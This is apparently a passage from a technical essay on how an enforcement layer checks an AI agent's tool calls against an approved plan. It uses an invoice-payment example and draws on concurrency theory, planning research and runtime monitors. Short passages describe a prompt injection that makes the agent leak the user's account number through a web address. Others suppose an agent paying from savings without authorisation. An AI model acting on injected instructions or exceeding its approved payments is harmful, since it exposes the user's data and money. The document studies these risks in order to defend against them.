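In the invoice plan with the ledger-first policy, either lookup can come first. Neither appears in the policy, so the model checker needs to explore only the runs that read the invoice first. After the payment, either the ledger update or the receipt can come next. Both are visible because they appear in the policy, so the model checker explores both continuations and finds that one breaks the policy. It examines two runs instead of four. Without the third condition, it could have explored only the run that updates the ledger first and missed the violation.

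The same condition applies to user approval. If a user approves one sequence and the enforcement layer accepts the whole class, the approval also covers orders the user never saw. This is safe only if neither the policy nor the user's unstated wishes distinguish between those orders. It would help to show the user the partial order, for example "steps 1 and 2 in either order, then 3, then 4 and 5 in either order." A user who wanted the ledger updated first could then notice that the plan doesn't require it.

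Several agents might also run the same plan at once, such as one per supplier. Enea, Farzan and Klumpp (2026), in *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions*, study programs in which any number of threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) follow the same code. A programmer proposes a smaller set of runs to check, such as those in which nothing interrupts a thread between paying and updating the ledger. Checking this set is enough if permitted swaps can turn every original run into one of its members.

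The swaps may work in only one direction. For example, checking a run that deposits money and then withdraws some also covers the run in which the withdrawal succeeds first, but checking the second run doesn't cover the first.

The guarantee covers postconditions, which are claims about the state at the end of a run, such as "every paid invoice has a ledger entry." A reviewer couldn't rely on the smaller set to check a claim about order, such as "the ledger entry comes before the receipt."

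How hard it is to confirm that a proposed set is large enough depends on whether threads wait for one another. Enea and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for threads that never wait. If threads use locks, the problem is coNP-hard even for a single uninterrupted block, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

### Allowing more orders when agents share data

Trace equivalence sometimes rejects harmless reorderings. Suppose two agents share a billing tool that has a "selected customer" field and sends statements to whoever is selected. Agent A selects customer 1 and sends a statement, then Agent B selects customer 2 and sends a statement. If Agent B did both steps first, each customer would still get the right statement.

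Trace equivalence doesn't allow this. Both selections write to the same field, and A's statement reads a field that B's selection changes, so none of the four calls can swap with its neighbour and the equivalence class contains only the original run.

A more permissive relation, reads-from equivalence, compares where each value came from. Two runs with the same steps are equivalent if:

- each thread performs its own steps in the same order;
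- each read gets its value from the same write.

If each agent keeps its two calls in order, the four calls can run in six orders. Two of those, A's pair followed by B's and B's pair followed by A's, are reads-from equivalent to the original. In the other four, at least one agent sends a statement to the wrong customer. Farzan and Mathur describe reads-from equivalence as the largest relation that is sound for every program, because any program that can produce one of two equivalent runs can also produce the other.

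One limitation for agents is that the relation doesn't allow any reordering of calls made one at a time, because they belong to a single thread. To apply the relation to the invoice plan, a designer would have to treat each step as its own thread and each result as a value that later steps read. The payment would then read the amount and the account, and the ledger update and the receipt would read the payment number. The same four orders would then be acceptable.

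Reads-from equivalence also ignores final values that no step reads. If one agent marks an invoice "paid", another marks it "disputed" and neither reads it afterwards, the two orders are equivalent even though they leave different records. That can be acceptable when a program discards its memory at the end, but not when the records persist, as in a ledger. A designer can fix this by adding an imaginary step that always comes last and reads every record.

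### The cost of a more permissive relation

The larger classes make some questions harder to answer, such as whether two given steps in a run could occur in the opposite order in some equivalent run. Under trace equivalence, a monitor can answer this by reading the run once with a fixed amount of memory. It lists the kinds of action that depend on the first step, directly or through a chain, adding the kind of each new action that depends on anything already listed. The list can't grow longer than the number of kinds of action, however long the run is.

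Farzan and Mathur proved in 2022 that no such shortcut exists for reads-from equivalence. A monitor that reads the run once needs memory proportional to the run's length. Their proof uses a run in which two threads' steps each encode a string of zeros and ones, and two particular steps can be swapped exactly when the strings differ. To determine whether the swap is allowed, the monitor has to store the whole first string until it has read the second.

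For any method, even one that rereads the run, the memory used multiplied by the time taken must grow at least as fast as the square of the run's length.

These limits are serious for program monitors, which may have to handle billions of events, but agent runs are much shorter. For a thousand calls, the square of the length is only a million. An enforcement layer that only has to compare a finished run with a plan can do so in linear time under either relation. Memory is therefore a poor reason to prefer trace equivalence for agents. A better reason is that trace equivalence requires only a list of independent pairs, while reads-from equivalence requires knowing which write supplied each value.

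### Moving groups of steps together

In the billing example, a selection and the statement that relies on it can safely move together. *Coarser Equivalences for Causal Concurrency* (Farzan and Mathur, 2024) calls such a group a grain. Two grains can swap if they come from different threads and, for any data that both use, every read is in the same grain as the write that supplied its value. A's pair and B's pair meet both conditions, so they can swap.

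Grain equivalence allows every reordering that trace equivalence allows, and more, yet a monitor can still check with a fixed amount of memory whether two steps could swap places. But it misses some harmless reorderings. For instance, two grains can't swap if a value passes from one to the other, even when swapping them would leave every read with the right value.

The steps in a grain don't have to be next to each other. *Enhanced Data Race Prediction Through Modular Reasoning* (2025) describes a graph of these grains, with an arrow from each grain to any later one that has a dependence with it. Grain B can move ahead of grain A if no path of arrows leads from A to B. Grains that form a loop have to stay together, with their steps in the original order.

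Farzan and Mathur's April 2026 paper takes a different approach because they also want to monitor more complicated policies. "Ledger before receipt" is simple enough to check across a whole class with a fixed amount of memory. But they prove that some policies can't be checked this way, including some that a finite-state machine can check on a single run. This holds for trace equivalence and every relation that includes it, so a relation between trace equivalence and reads-from equivalence wouldn't help.

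They therefore limit how much a run can be rearranged. In a *k*-sliced reordering:

1. Divide the steps into *k* + 1 groups, keeping the original order within each group.
2. Put the groups one after another.
3. Accept the result if it is reads-from equivalent to the original run.

The billing example needs one cut, with B's calls in the first group and A's in the second. Each increase in *k* allows more reorderings, and with enough cuts the method allows everything that reads-from equivalence does. For any fixed *k*, a monitor can check any finite-state policy in one pass with a fixed amount of memory. A designer can therefore choose how many reorderings to cover, with more reorderings requiring more computation.

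For a fixed *k*, this isn't an equivalence relation, because it isn't symmetric. If two threads take turns, one cut is enough to put all of the first thread's steps before all of the second's, but restoring the alternation takes more cuts the more turns there are. A designer who uses the method to approve runs must therefore check whether the plan can be reordered into the run, not the reverse.

The number of cuts is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to whether a run is harmful. Turning the approved invoice plan into 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 is harmless and takes two cuts, with groups {2}, {1, 3, 5} and {4}. The early receipt takes only one, with groups {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4}, so by this count it is closer to the plan even though it is harmful. Only the reads-from test identifies it as the harmful run.

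### Recovering a partial order from a list of steps

Users and planners often write plans as numbered lists, even when some of the order is arbitrary. Researchers in automated planning have long studied how to remove the unnecessary constraints. In their models, each action has preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and effects, which it makes true or false. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, list three reasons to keep two steps in order:

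| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The first step provides something the second needs | The payment produces the number that the receipt quotes |
| The first step needs something the second removes | The agent reads an invoice before deleting it |
| The first step removes something the second provides for a later step | The agent clears an old ledger status before setting it to "paid" for a report |

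Explanation-based order generalization uses these reasons to turn a list into a partial order. For each precondition, it links the earliest step that can supply it to the step that needs it. It keeps any step that could undo the supplied fact either before the supplying step or after the step that needs the fact. It drops all other ordering constraints. On the invoice plan, it would keep the payment after both lookups and before the other two steps, which again leaves four orders.

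*Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 1998) counts a partial-order plan as valid only if every sequence consistent with it is valid. In planning, a sequence is usually valid if each action can run when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. Validity is a weaker requirement than trace equivalence, because two valid sequences can leave different values in records that the goal doesn't mention. If the goal is only that the vendor has been paid, a planner could accept an order that leaves the ledger wrong. An enforcement layer that uses these methods needs a goal that covers everything the user cares about.

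### Removing constraints or reversing them

Bäckström distinguishes two ways to change a plan's order. Deordering only removes constraints, while reordering can also add or reverse them. His example is a factory that assembles toy cars. The original plan is to mount the wheels and then the top, and it takes 29 time units if the steps run one at a time.

Deordering lets some steps overlap, which cuts the time to 25 units. The two mounting steps must stay ordered because the chassis can be in only one place at a time, and deordering can't reverse them. Reordering can put the top on first, which lets the factory prepare the tyres at the same time. Bäckström gives 16 units for the result. Moving the chassis and mounting the parts take at least 18 units by the durations listed in the same paper, which is still far below 25.

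A deordered plan still allows the original sequence, but a reordered plan may forbid it, and this difference matters for plan approval. The faster plan for the toy car requires the top to go on first, so following the original instructions exactly would violate it. An enforcement layer can reasonably deorder an approved plan, as long as it keeps any order the user wanted for its own sake, but it should send a reordered plan back to the user for approval.

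Finding the least constrained version is hard in general. Bäckström considers three definitions:

- No remaining constraint can be removed from the plan without making it invalid.
- No other deordering of the plan has fewer constraints.
- No other reordering of the plan has fewer constraints.

An algorithm can reach the first in polynomial time by removing constraints until no more can be removed. The other two are NP-hard, and even getting close to the best answer is difficult, because an early choice can rule out later ones. For example, if two steps could supply the same fact, the choice of supplier affects which constraints are needed elsewhere.

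An enforcement layer doesn't need the smallest sufficient set of ordering constraints, because a few extra constraints would only block some harmless runs, while missing constraints would allow harmful ones. For short plans, an exact search for the smallest set may be practical anyway.

### Which methods free the most steps

In September 2026, Islam and colleagues compared methods on 3,345 plans from 46 domains used in planning competitions. They measured flexibility as the share of pairs of steps that have no fixed order:

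flex = 1 − (number of ordered pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

where *n* is the number of steps. The invoice plan has ten pairs, and eight are ordered once implied constraints count, so its flex is 0.2. The ledger-first policy orders a ninth pair and reduces flex to 0.1.

| Method | Plans solved | Mean flex | Mean time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only orderings with a reason | 100% | 0.247 | 1.06 seconds |
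| Search for the minimum reordering | 81.4% | 0.247 | 29.3 seconds |
| The same search, also changing arguments | 47.8% | 0.249 | 58.8 seconds |
| Group steps into blocks | 100% | 0.339 | 44.0 seconds |
| Group steps and replace some blocks | 100% | 0.341 | 47.4 seconds |

The search methods did surprisingly badly, given that they look for the smallest possible number of constraints. The scoring can explain only a little of this. When a method failed on a plan, Islam and colleagues gave it the flex of the simplest method, the first in the table. But the minimum-reordering search solved more than four-fifths of the plans, and its average still matches the simplest method's to three decimal places. Its average gain on the plans it solved was therefore at most about 0.001.

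Islam and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the plans. The searches have to work with the existing dependencies between individual steps, while grouping steps into blocks makes some of those dependencies irrelevant. In the billing example, the four calls have to stay in their original order when taken one at a time, so flex is 0. If each selection and its statement form a block, the blocks can run in either order and only the order inside each block is fixed, so flex rises to 0.67. Replacing blocks with different steps added little on these benchmarks, and it raises the separate question of when a substitute is acceptable.

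However, the flex score exaggerates the benefit of blocks because it doesn't account for the fact that steps from different blocks can't be interleaved. In the billing example, the plan with blocks has a flex of 0.67 but allows only two sequences. An ordinary partial order with the same score would allow six, including the four that send a statement to the wrong customer.

For enforcement, the simplest method looks like a good place to start because it solved every plan in about a second on average and gives a reason for each constraint it keeps. Blocks are worth the extra time if agents often work on several similar items in one run. We can't learn how often that happens in office work from the benchmarks, which are formal planning problems.

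### When the independence relation is wrong

All the methods above rely on the information they are given about actions. Mazurkiewicz's theorem guarantees that the partial order matches the equivalence class for any independence relation, even a false one, so it can't show that two real tools are independent. For steps that access a program's memory, a designer can usually determine independence from the locations each step reads and writes. In a planning benchmark, the problem file defines every precondition and effect, so the description is correct by construction. An agent's tools don't come with a reliable list of what they read and write, or with a complete definition of their preconditions and effects.

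A single wrong entry can make many invalid orderings count as equivalent. Suppose a designer lists the payment and the receipt as independent, forgetting that the receipt includes the payment number. The receipt can then go anywhere in the sequence, and the class grows from four orderings to ten. In six of them, the receipt goes out before the payment. The comparison software would accept all six even if it had no bugs.

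The opposite error, listing the two lookups as dependent, does less harm. It shrinks the class from four orders to two, so the enforcement layer blocks some harmless runs. Treating a pair as dependent is therefore safer until there is good evidence that it is independent.

One way to test whether two calls are dependent is to run them in both orders on a test account. Any difference in the results proves that they are. Matching results are weaker evidence that the calls are independent, because they may conflict only in states that nobody tested. For example, two withdrawals conflict when the balance covers only one of them, which a test account with plenty of money would never reveal.

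## When an added lookup or a replaced tool changes nothing that matters

Trace equivalence can't cover added or replaced calls. An enforcement layer therefore needs one rule for when to ignore an added lookup, such as the balance check, and another for when one tool can substitute for another, such as sending a chat message instead of the email.

### Hiding the added lookup

Theories of concurrent systems describe a system by its states and the labelled steps between them. A designer can ignore a kind of step by relabelling it as τ (tau), a silent step that observers can't see. Two systems are weakly trace equivalent if they can produce the same sequences of visible steps. With the balance check relabelled, the run becomes 1, 2, τ, 3, 4, 5, whose visible steps match the approved plan. An enforcement layer can then compare the visible steps with the plan's partial order, so it also accepts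 a run that adds the check and swaps the two planned lookups.

If the designer labels every lookup as silent, the plan itself shrinks to 3, 4, 5, and an agent that pays without looking up the vendor matches it. It is safer to label as silent only the lookups that the plan doesn't list. The theory also can't detect a mislabelled step. If someone labels a payment as silent, the comparison ignores it.

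### Ignoring repeated states

Another approach is to compare states instead of steps. A lookup that changes no stored data leaves the state as it was, so the same state appears twice in a row, which is called stuttering. Lamport (1993), in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, explains it with the specification of a clock that displays hours and minutes. A clock that also displays seconds ought to meet the same specification. If we ignore the seconds, its display reads 11:23, 11:23, 11:23, 11:24, so it meets the specification only if the specification allows repeated states.

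Two sequences are stuttering equivalent if they differ only by finite repetitions. *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* (Merz, 2026) gives the example of "abbccca" and "aaaabc", each repeated forever, which are equivalent because both reduce to "abc" repeated forever. The patterns "abac" and "aaaabcc" are not equivalent, because the first returns to a between b and c.

Designers often write rules about runs in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Most of these operators ignore stuttering:

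| Formula | When it is true | Can repeating a state change it? |
|---|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds now and in every later state | No |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds now or in some later state | No |
| *p* until *q* | *q* holds at some point, and *p* holds in every state before that | No |
| next *p* | *p* holds in the state immediately after this one | Yes |

A repeated state is identical to one already in the sequence, so it can't break an "always" rule or satisfy an "eventually" rule that was false before. But it can delay a state that a rule requires to come next. An agent can check the balance at any point without breaking the rule "no receipt until the payment exists". The rule "the ledger is marked paid in the state immediately after the payment" fails if the agent checks the balance between paying and updating the ledger.

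*Events in Linear-Time Properties* notes that stuttering never affects formulas without "next". Peled and Wilke (1997) proved in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* that, conversely, any linear temporal property unaffected by stuttering can be written without "next". A designer who wants rules that tolerate harmless lookups can therefore ban "next" without losing any such rule.

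Lamport introduced the idea in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983). In *Stuttering Steps* (2018), he compared a system's execution to the frames of a video. A faster camera captures the same state in more frames without changing what the system does. A specification that required a clock's minute display to change at every step would imply that no clock anywhere displays seconds. A plan that required every step to change the ledger would be just as odd, since it would forbid any other step between those changes.

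Added lookups are harmless only if they eventually stop. An agent that checks the balance forever never breaks a rule about what must not happen, but it also never pays the vendor. An enforcement layer therefore needs a limit on added lookups or a deadline for the next planned step.

Whether the balance check repeats a state depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the bank's access log or the number of requests the agent has left today, the check changes the state and the argument from stuttering no longer applies.

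### Systems with the same traces

Two systems can produce the same traces and still respond differently to their users. In *A Complete Inference System for a Class of Regular Behaviours*, Milner (1984) describes two machines that can both produce *ab* and *ac*. The first accepts *a* and then either *b* or *c*. The second also accepts *a*, but then it accepts only *b* on some occasions and only *c* on others, for reasons the observer can't control, so it sometimes refuses *b* after *a*.

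Suppose a payment tool lets the user approve or cancel each payment the agent drafts, but a faulty version sometimes offers only approval and sometimes only cancellation. Both versions could log the same sequences, with some drafts approved and others cancelled, so the logs wouldn't show that a user had wanted to cancel and couldn't.

Bisimulation detects the difference. It is a relation that pairs states of one system with states of the other, including the two starting states. If two states are paired, every step from either one must have a matching step from the other with the same label, and the resulting states must also be paired. No state in the faulty tool can be paired with the state in which the user can both approve and cancel, so no bisimulation exists. Milner also describes a machine whose hidden choice doesn't matter. It enters one of two branches after *a*, but each branch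 accepts both *b* and *c*. This machine is bisimilar to the first because the choice of branch never affects what happens later.

Silent steps complicate the matching. Milner's weak bisimulation, also called observation equivalence, allows any number of silent steps before or after each matching step. Van Glabbeek and Weijland argue in *Branching Time and Abstraction* that this can hide a real difference. In terms of the payment tool, their example compares these two systems:

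- After the draft, the user can cancel until the tool silently locks the payment. After that, the user can only approve it.
- The tool works in the same way, except that it sometimes locks the payment at the moment of drafting.

An agent that drafts and then silently locks is weakly bisimilar to one that can also lock at the moment of drafting, because locking at that moment looks the same as locking silently just afterwards. But only the first agent guarantees that every run includes a moment when the user could still cancel. Van Glabbeek and Weijland's branching bisimulation distinguishes the two because it also requires the intermediate states to match.

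Two other versions lie between weak and branching bisimulation, but a designer often doesn't have to choose among the four. They all give the same answer if one of the two systems being compared has no silent steps. An approved plan usually has none, because someone wrote down every step in it.

When the choice of equivalence does matter, software can help compare the options. *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace Semantics* (Bisping and Jansen, 2024) presents a method that tests a pair of systems against a range of equivalences at once, although the time it needs can grow exponentially. One of the paper's examples is easy to adapt to agents. Suppose two agents each decide whether to pay or reject an invoice, make any number of lookups, and then act. One always keeps to its decision, while the other can change it during any lookup. Both can produce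 the same traces, but with the lookups hidden, only the first agent can reach a state from which it will never pay.

A trace records a single path through a system, so it can't show which of these agents produced it. An enforcement layer with access only to the trace can't determine whether a lookup influenced the decision to pay, but it can still check whether the user approved the payment.

### Deleting the lookup and comparing what others see

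Security researchers have a more direct test for whether an action affects other people, which is to delete it and see whether they notice. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call this noninterference. They model a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user an output. A group *G* using the commands in set *A* does not interfere with user *u* if

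out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w*′, *u*) for every sequence of commands *w*

where out(*w*, *u*) is what *u* sees after *w*, and *w*′ is *w* without the commands in *A* that came from *G*. For example, suppose a file doesn't exist at the start and a group's commands for creating and editing it don't interfere with a certain user. The system will always tell that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever the group does.

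In the invoice example, *G* is the agent and *A* contains only the balance check. If we delete the check, the vendor gets the same payment and receipt, and the accounts department sees the same ledger. The bank receives one fewer request, so the check does interfere with the bank. That is normally fine, since banks expect customers to check their balances, but the designer has to specify which observers matter.

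The equation has to hold for every sequence, so one successful replay is weak evidence for it. Suppose the bank accepts 100 requests a day. Deleting a balance check makes no difference early in the day. But if the check is the hundredth request, the bank refuses the payment that follows, so the vendor is paid that day only if the check is deleted.

Goguen and Meseguer also define a conditional version, which deletes a command only if the history before it satisfies a condition. They use it for permissions that change over time, such as when one user passes an ability to another. For the balance check, the condition could be that at least two requests remain, one for the check and one for the payment.

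The test is seriously limited for agents because it keeps all the other commands fixed. This is reasonable for human users, whose decisions are outside the model, but an agent's later calls can depend on what a lookup returned. Suppose an agent checks the balance, finds it too low, and pays from the user's savings account instead. Deleting the check leaves the savings payment in place, so the vendor sees the same thing either way and the test detects no interference.

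Rerunning the agent without the check might reveal the check's influence. However, a language model can act differently on two identical runs, so distinguishing that influence from chance would take many runs.

Goguen and Meseguer also exclude what people can infer from information they are allowed to see, and anything they learn outside the modelled outputs. If the model doesn't include timing, for example, the test can't detect a lookup that reveals something by delaying the next message.

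### Four conditions for a harmless lookup

Some defences approve lookups automatically because reading seems harmless. That is a reasonable assumption only if the lookup meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't secretly write anything that matters.
2. Its query doesn't send private data to someone who shouldn't have it.
3. It doesn't use up a quota or budget that the planned calls need.
4. It doesn't lead to a consequential call that the user hasn't authorised.

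Many tool calls that people think of as reading also change something. Opening an email usually marks it as read, so a colleague who works through the unread messages might never see it. A balance check may add a line to the bank's access log or update the time of the last login. The added check changes nothing that matters if nobody acts on those records, but it does matter if, say, the bank locks accounts after an unusual number of requests. A read-only label on the tool is some evidence that an added call is harmless, but the developer may have considered only the main data and not the logs.

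**Private data in the query.** Whoever runs a lookup service can see what the agent looks up. If an agent searches the web for a vendor's name and "unpaid invoice dispute", the search company learns about the dispute. An attacker can exploit this by injecting an instruction to open a web page whose address contains the user's account number, then reading the number in the server's log. The balance check passes if it sends the account number only to the bank that issued it, but may fail if it goes through another company that the user never agreed to share the account with.

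Checking queries one at a time can miss a leak. A single request for a company's credit rating reveals little, but requests about every firm in a small industry could suggest that the user is planning a takeover. Goguen and Meseguer's definition leaves out this kind of inference.

**Quota and budget.** A lookup that uses a limited resource conflicts with the planned calls only when it leaves too little for them. An enforcement layer can reserve enough requests and money for the rest of the plan and allow extra lookups only from what remains. The balance check will usually be allowed because it is free and uses one request, but a credit report that costs 30 euros might not be.

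An added balance lookup can matter because its result may change the agent's later consequential calls. If the balance is too low, the user would presumably be happy for the agent to stop and ask, but they didn't authorise it to pay from savings, pay half the invoice or apply for an overdraft. The result can also contain a prompt injection. There is little room for one if the bank's tool returns only a number, but many such tools also return recent transactions, and anyone who sends the user a small payment can write its description.

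An enforcement layer can assess the first three conditions before the lookup runs if it has enough information about the tool. It can assess the fourth only when the agent proposes its next consequential call. It should check that call against the plan, including the account and the amount, as strictly as if the lookup had never happened. This check stops the savings payment even if nobody knows why the agent proposed it. But the check doesn't help if the lookup makes the agent stop halfway, so the layer also has to detect when a planned call is missing.

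### When one tool can replace another

In programming, the usual test for a replacement compares contracts. A contract states what must be true before a call (its precondition) and what the call guarantees afterwards (its postcondition). Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing set out the standard rule in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), for cases in which one type of object stands in for another. Applied to tools, a new tool can replace an old one if:

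- the old precondition implies the new one, so the new tool requires no more;
- the new postcondition implies the old one, so the new tool guarantees no less.

The rule works in one direction only. Suppose a bank offers two payment tools:

| Tool | Requires | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transfer | An amount up to 10,000 euros | The money arrives within two days |
| Fast transfer | An amount up to 50,000 euros | The money arrives the same day |

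The fast transfer can replace the standard one, because it accepts every payment that the standard one accepts and delivers sooner. The reverse doesn't work, because the standard transfer would reject a payment of 20,000 euros and might deliver a smaller one too late. Replacement works in both directions only if the two contracts are logically equivalent. Replacement is therefore a form of refinement, and an enforcement layer that treated it as symmetric could let an agent replace a tool with a worse one.

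Liskov and Wing also require the replacement to preserve properties that hold over an object's whole history. For example, users of an archive may rely on it never losing an entry. A new archive might add and retrieve entries just as well but also offer a delete command. Its add and retrieve commands would satisfy the rule for individual calls, but it would not be a valid replacement because entries could now disappear.

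### Email replaced by chat

Suppose the contract for step 5 of the invoice plan says only that the vendor receives the payment number. The chat tool also guarantees this, but it may still fail the other half of the rule. It requires a chat account, while the email tool requires an email address, and a vendor can have one without the other. Chat is therefore not a general replacement for email, but in a particular run the enforcement layer can just check that this vendor has a chat account.

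Even then, the contract says nothing about several things the user may care about:

| Omitted from the contract | Email | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The addresses on the message | Everyone in the channel, and perhaps people who join later |
| Permissions | Access to send from the accounts mailbox | Access to the chat service, which may also let the agent read other conversations |
| Reversibility | The sender usually can't retrieve a delivered message | The sender may be able to edit or delete it |
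| Audit record | A copy in the sent folder, which the accounts department may archive | A chat history that may expire or belong to another company |

These can't be reduced to a single score because reversibility is both an advantage and a drawback. Being able to delete a message is useful if the agent sends the wrong amount, but it also makes the message less reliable as a receipt, because either side might later wonder whether someone had edited it.

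The problem here is in the contracts, since the contract rule can only compare what they mention. A designer could have them require that only the vendor can read the receipt and that a permanent copy reaches the accounts archive. A message in a shared channel would then fail, while a private message that the chat service copies to the archive might pass. But someone has to write these requirements for every tool, and they will sometimes be stricter than the user intended.

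Without such requirements, the sensible default is to ask the user. At least one automatic verifier is stricter and rejects substituted messaging tools. The default can be looser for lookups, because a replacement lookup that meets the four conditions can do harm only through the value it returns. That value must still come from the right source.

### Replacing a group of steps

Sometimes no single tool can replace another, but a group of steps can. Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, replace blocks, which are groups of planned steps that other steps can't interrupt. Their aim is to free up the order of the plan, but the algorithm also gives a precise test for whether a substitution keeps the plan valid:

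1. For each fact the new block needs, find the earliest step that can supply it. If nothing can, reject the substitution.
2. Check that the new block supplies every fact that later steps, or the goal, were getting from the old block. If it doesn't, reject the substitution.
3. Remove the old block.
4. Look for any step that could undo a fact between the step that supplies it and the step that needs it, and move that step earlier or later.
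5. If moving it would create a loop in the ordering, try merging the conflict away by letting one of the two blocks do the other's work. If that fails too, reject the substitution.

Steps 1 and 2 resemble the contract rule, but they are more lenient because they apply to only one plan. The new block may require more than the old one if this plan meets the extra requirements, and it may guarantee less if nothing in this plan relies on the missing guarantees.

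To find candidate replacements, the software picks two blocks that must run in a fixed order and tries to make one independent of the other. It sets up a small planning problem starting from the state the plan would reach without the other block. The goal is to supply the same facts as the block being replaced without disturbing facts that later steps need. An ordinary planner then proposes solutions, and the software accepts one only if it makes the whole plan more flexible without increasing its cost.

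Noor and Siddiqui prove that every substitution their method accepts leaves the plan valid. They also prove that it misses some valid substitutions, partly because it always uses the earliest supplier of a fact, even when a later one would avoid a conflict. For enforcement, missing a valid substitution is better than accepting an invalid one, because it causes a false block rather than a false pass.

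Their example is a lift that starts on floor 3. It takes one passenger from floor 2 to floor 3, and then another from floor 1 to floor 2. The plan has nine steps in a fixed order, so its flex, the share of pairs of steps with no fixed order, is 0. The method improves it in stages:

- Grouping the steps for each passenger into a block lets the two trips happen in either order. Of the 36 pairs of steps, 16 no longer have a fixed order, so flex rises to 0.44.
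- If a second lift is waiting on floor 1, a block of three steps that uses it can replace the second passenger's block of four. Flex rises to 0.54.
- The first lift no longer has to go back down after its trip, so the software can remove that step.

Noor and Siddiqui give a final flex of 0.75, but by their own formula it should be 0.57. The seven remaining steps form one chain of four and one of three, so 12 of the 21 pairs have no fixed order.

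The second lift also allows the trips to happen at the same time. Two blocks that use the same lift can run in either order but not in parallel. Noor and Siddiqui (2024) measure these two properties separately in *Improving Execution Concurrency in Partial-Order Plans via Block-Substitution*. An agent that runs calls in parallel needs a guarantee that they can run at the same time, not just in either order.

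Noor and Siddiqui tested the full method on 3,826 plans from 32 domains used in planning competitions:

| Stage | Mean flex afterwards | Plans improved by this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only orderings with a reason | 0.200 | Starting point |
| Replace single steps | 0.213 | 427 |
| Group steps into blocks | 0.323 | 2,324 |
| Replace steps and blocks | 0.325 | 425 |

Grouping produced most of the gain, as in Islam and colleagues' comparison, and the two substitution stages account for only 0.015 of the total 0.125. In a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms, grouping raised mean flex from 0.017 to 0.713 without replacing anything. Noor and Siddiqui explain that substitution helps only when the problem has spare resources, such as a second lift. Substitution improved 122 of 130 woodworking plans, but those were already very flexible. There is therefore little reason for an enforcement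 layer to start replacing steps just to allow them in more orders. The stronger reason to use the method is to judge replacements the agent itself proposes.

As with reordered plans, validity depends only on the facts that appear in the plan's steps and goal. In the original lift plan, the first lift finishes on floor 2. After the substitution, it finishes on floor 3, and the second lift has also moved. These differences don't affect validity because the goal concerns only the passengers, but they could matter to someone waiting for a lift on floor 1.

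The same problem could be much more serious in the invoice plan. Suppose the planning model has a single fact, "the agent has an account number for the vendor". Reading the invoice and looking up the vendor both make this fact true, so the algorithm could accept a plan that skips the lookup and pays the account listed on a forged invoice. The designer can prevent this by including the number's source in the fact, so that the payment requires "an account number from the vendor record". Reading the invoice then doesn't meet the requirement, so the algorithm rejects the substitution at step 2.

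## Checking equivalence while the agent is still running

An agent may be unable to take back a payment or an email, so comparing the run with the plan after it finishes is too late. The enforcement layer has to decide on each call before the call takes effect, based only on the run so far. In the invoice example, after the two lookups and the payment, it can't determine whether the agent will update the ledger or stop. It can therefore check only whether the run could still become equivalent to the plan.

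### Following a partially ordered plan

If the plan is a partial order, there is a simple way to answer this. For each step, the software stores its predecessors, which are the steps that have to come before it. When the agent proposes a call, the software does the following:

1. Look for an unused step in the plan that matches the call.
2. Check that all of that step's predecessors have succeeded.
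3. If both checks pass, mark the step as used and let the call run. Otherwise, block the call.
4. When the run ends, report any step that the agent has not completed.

In the invoice plan, the lookups have no predecessors, the payment has both lookups, and the ledger update and the receipt each have the payment. This is what happens when the agent tries to send the receipt early:

| Proposed call | Steps completed | Missing predecessor | Decision |
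|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice (1) | None | None | Allow |
| Look up the vendor (2) | 1 | None | Allow |
| Email the receipt (5) | 1, 2 | Payment | Block |
| Pay the vendor (3) | 1, 2 | None | Allow |
| Update the ledger (4) | 1, 2, 3 | None | Allow |
| Email the receipt (5) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | Allow |

The agent loses one call and can then rewrite the receipt with the real payment number. A comparison after the run would have found the same mistake, but only after the vendor had received the faulty receipt.

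The check is exact for runs of planned steps. It never allows a step before its predecessors, so every complete run it accepts follows one of the plan's permitted orders. An earlier choice of order also never leaves the agent stuck. A partial order has no loops, so whenever steps remain, at least one of them has all its predecessors done. For the invoice plan, the check accepts the same four orders as trace equivalence.

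Matching is harder when the plan leaves an argument blank. Suppose a plan includes one email to the vendor and one to anybody in the address book, which also lists the vendor. The agent emails the vendor first. If the software counts this as the email to anybody, it will later block a legitimate email to a colleague. The software should keep both possible matches until a later call rules one out.

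The enforcement layer also has to check whether a call succeeded. If the bank's reply to the payment gets lost, the layer should check with the bank whether the payment went through before it allows either the receipt or a second payment.

### What a monitor should guarantee

The theory of runtime enforcement deals with the same problem for programs in general. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, model a monitor as a machine that receives the actions a program wants to perform and outputs the actions that actually take effect. They require two things of it:

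- Soundness: the output always obeys the policy.
- Transparency: if the program's own actions already obey the policy, the monitor preserves their meaning.

They compare four kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What it can do | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stop the program | End the run when the agent tries to send the early receipt |
| Suppression automaton | Stop the program or drop single actions | Drop the early receipt and let the run continue |
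| Insertion automaton | Stop the program or add actions | Look up the vendor if the agent has forgotten to |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Hold the receipt back and send it after the payment |

The plan check is close to a suppression automaton, but it also notifies the agent of the block. An edit automaton could hold the receipt back, but that would work badly here because the agent wrote its text before the payment number existed.

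How much these powers help depends on how strictly we read transparency. Ligatti and colleagues define precise enforcement as requiring the monitor to let each action of an acceptable run through before it examines the next. If the program might perform any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor can then enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violations no later action can repair, such as "no receipt before the payment". "Every payment has a ledger entry" is not a safety property, because the entry can come later. If the monitor lets the payment through, the entry may never follow, and if it holds the payment back, its enforcement is no longer precise.

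Effective enforcement is looser. The designer chooses an equivalence relation ≅, and for every input sequence σ the monitor has to produce an output σ′ such that:

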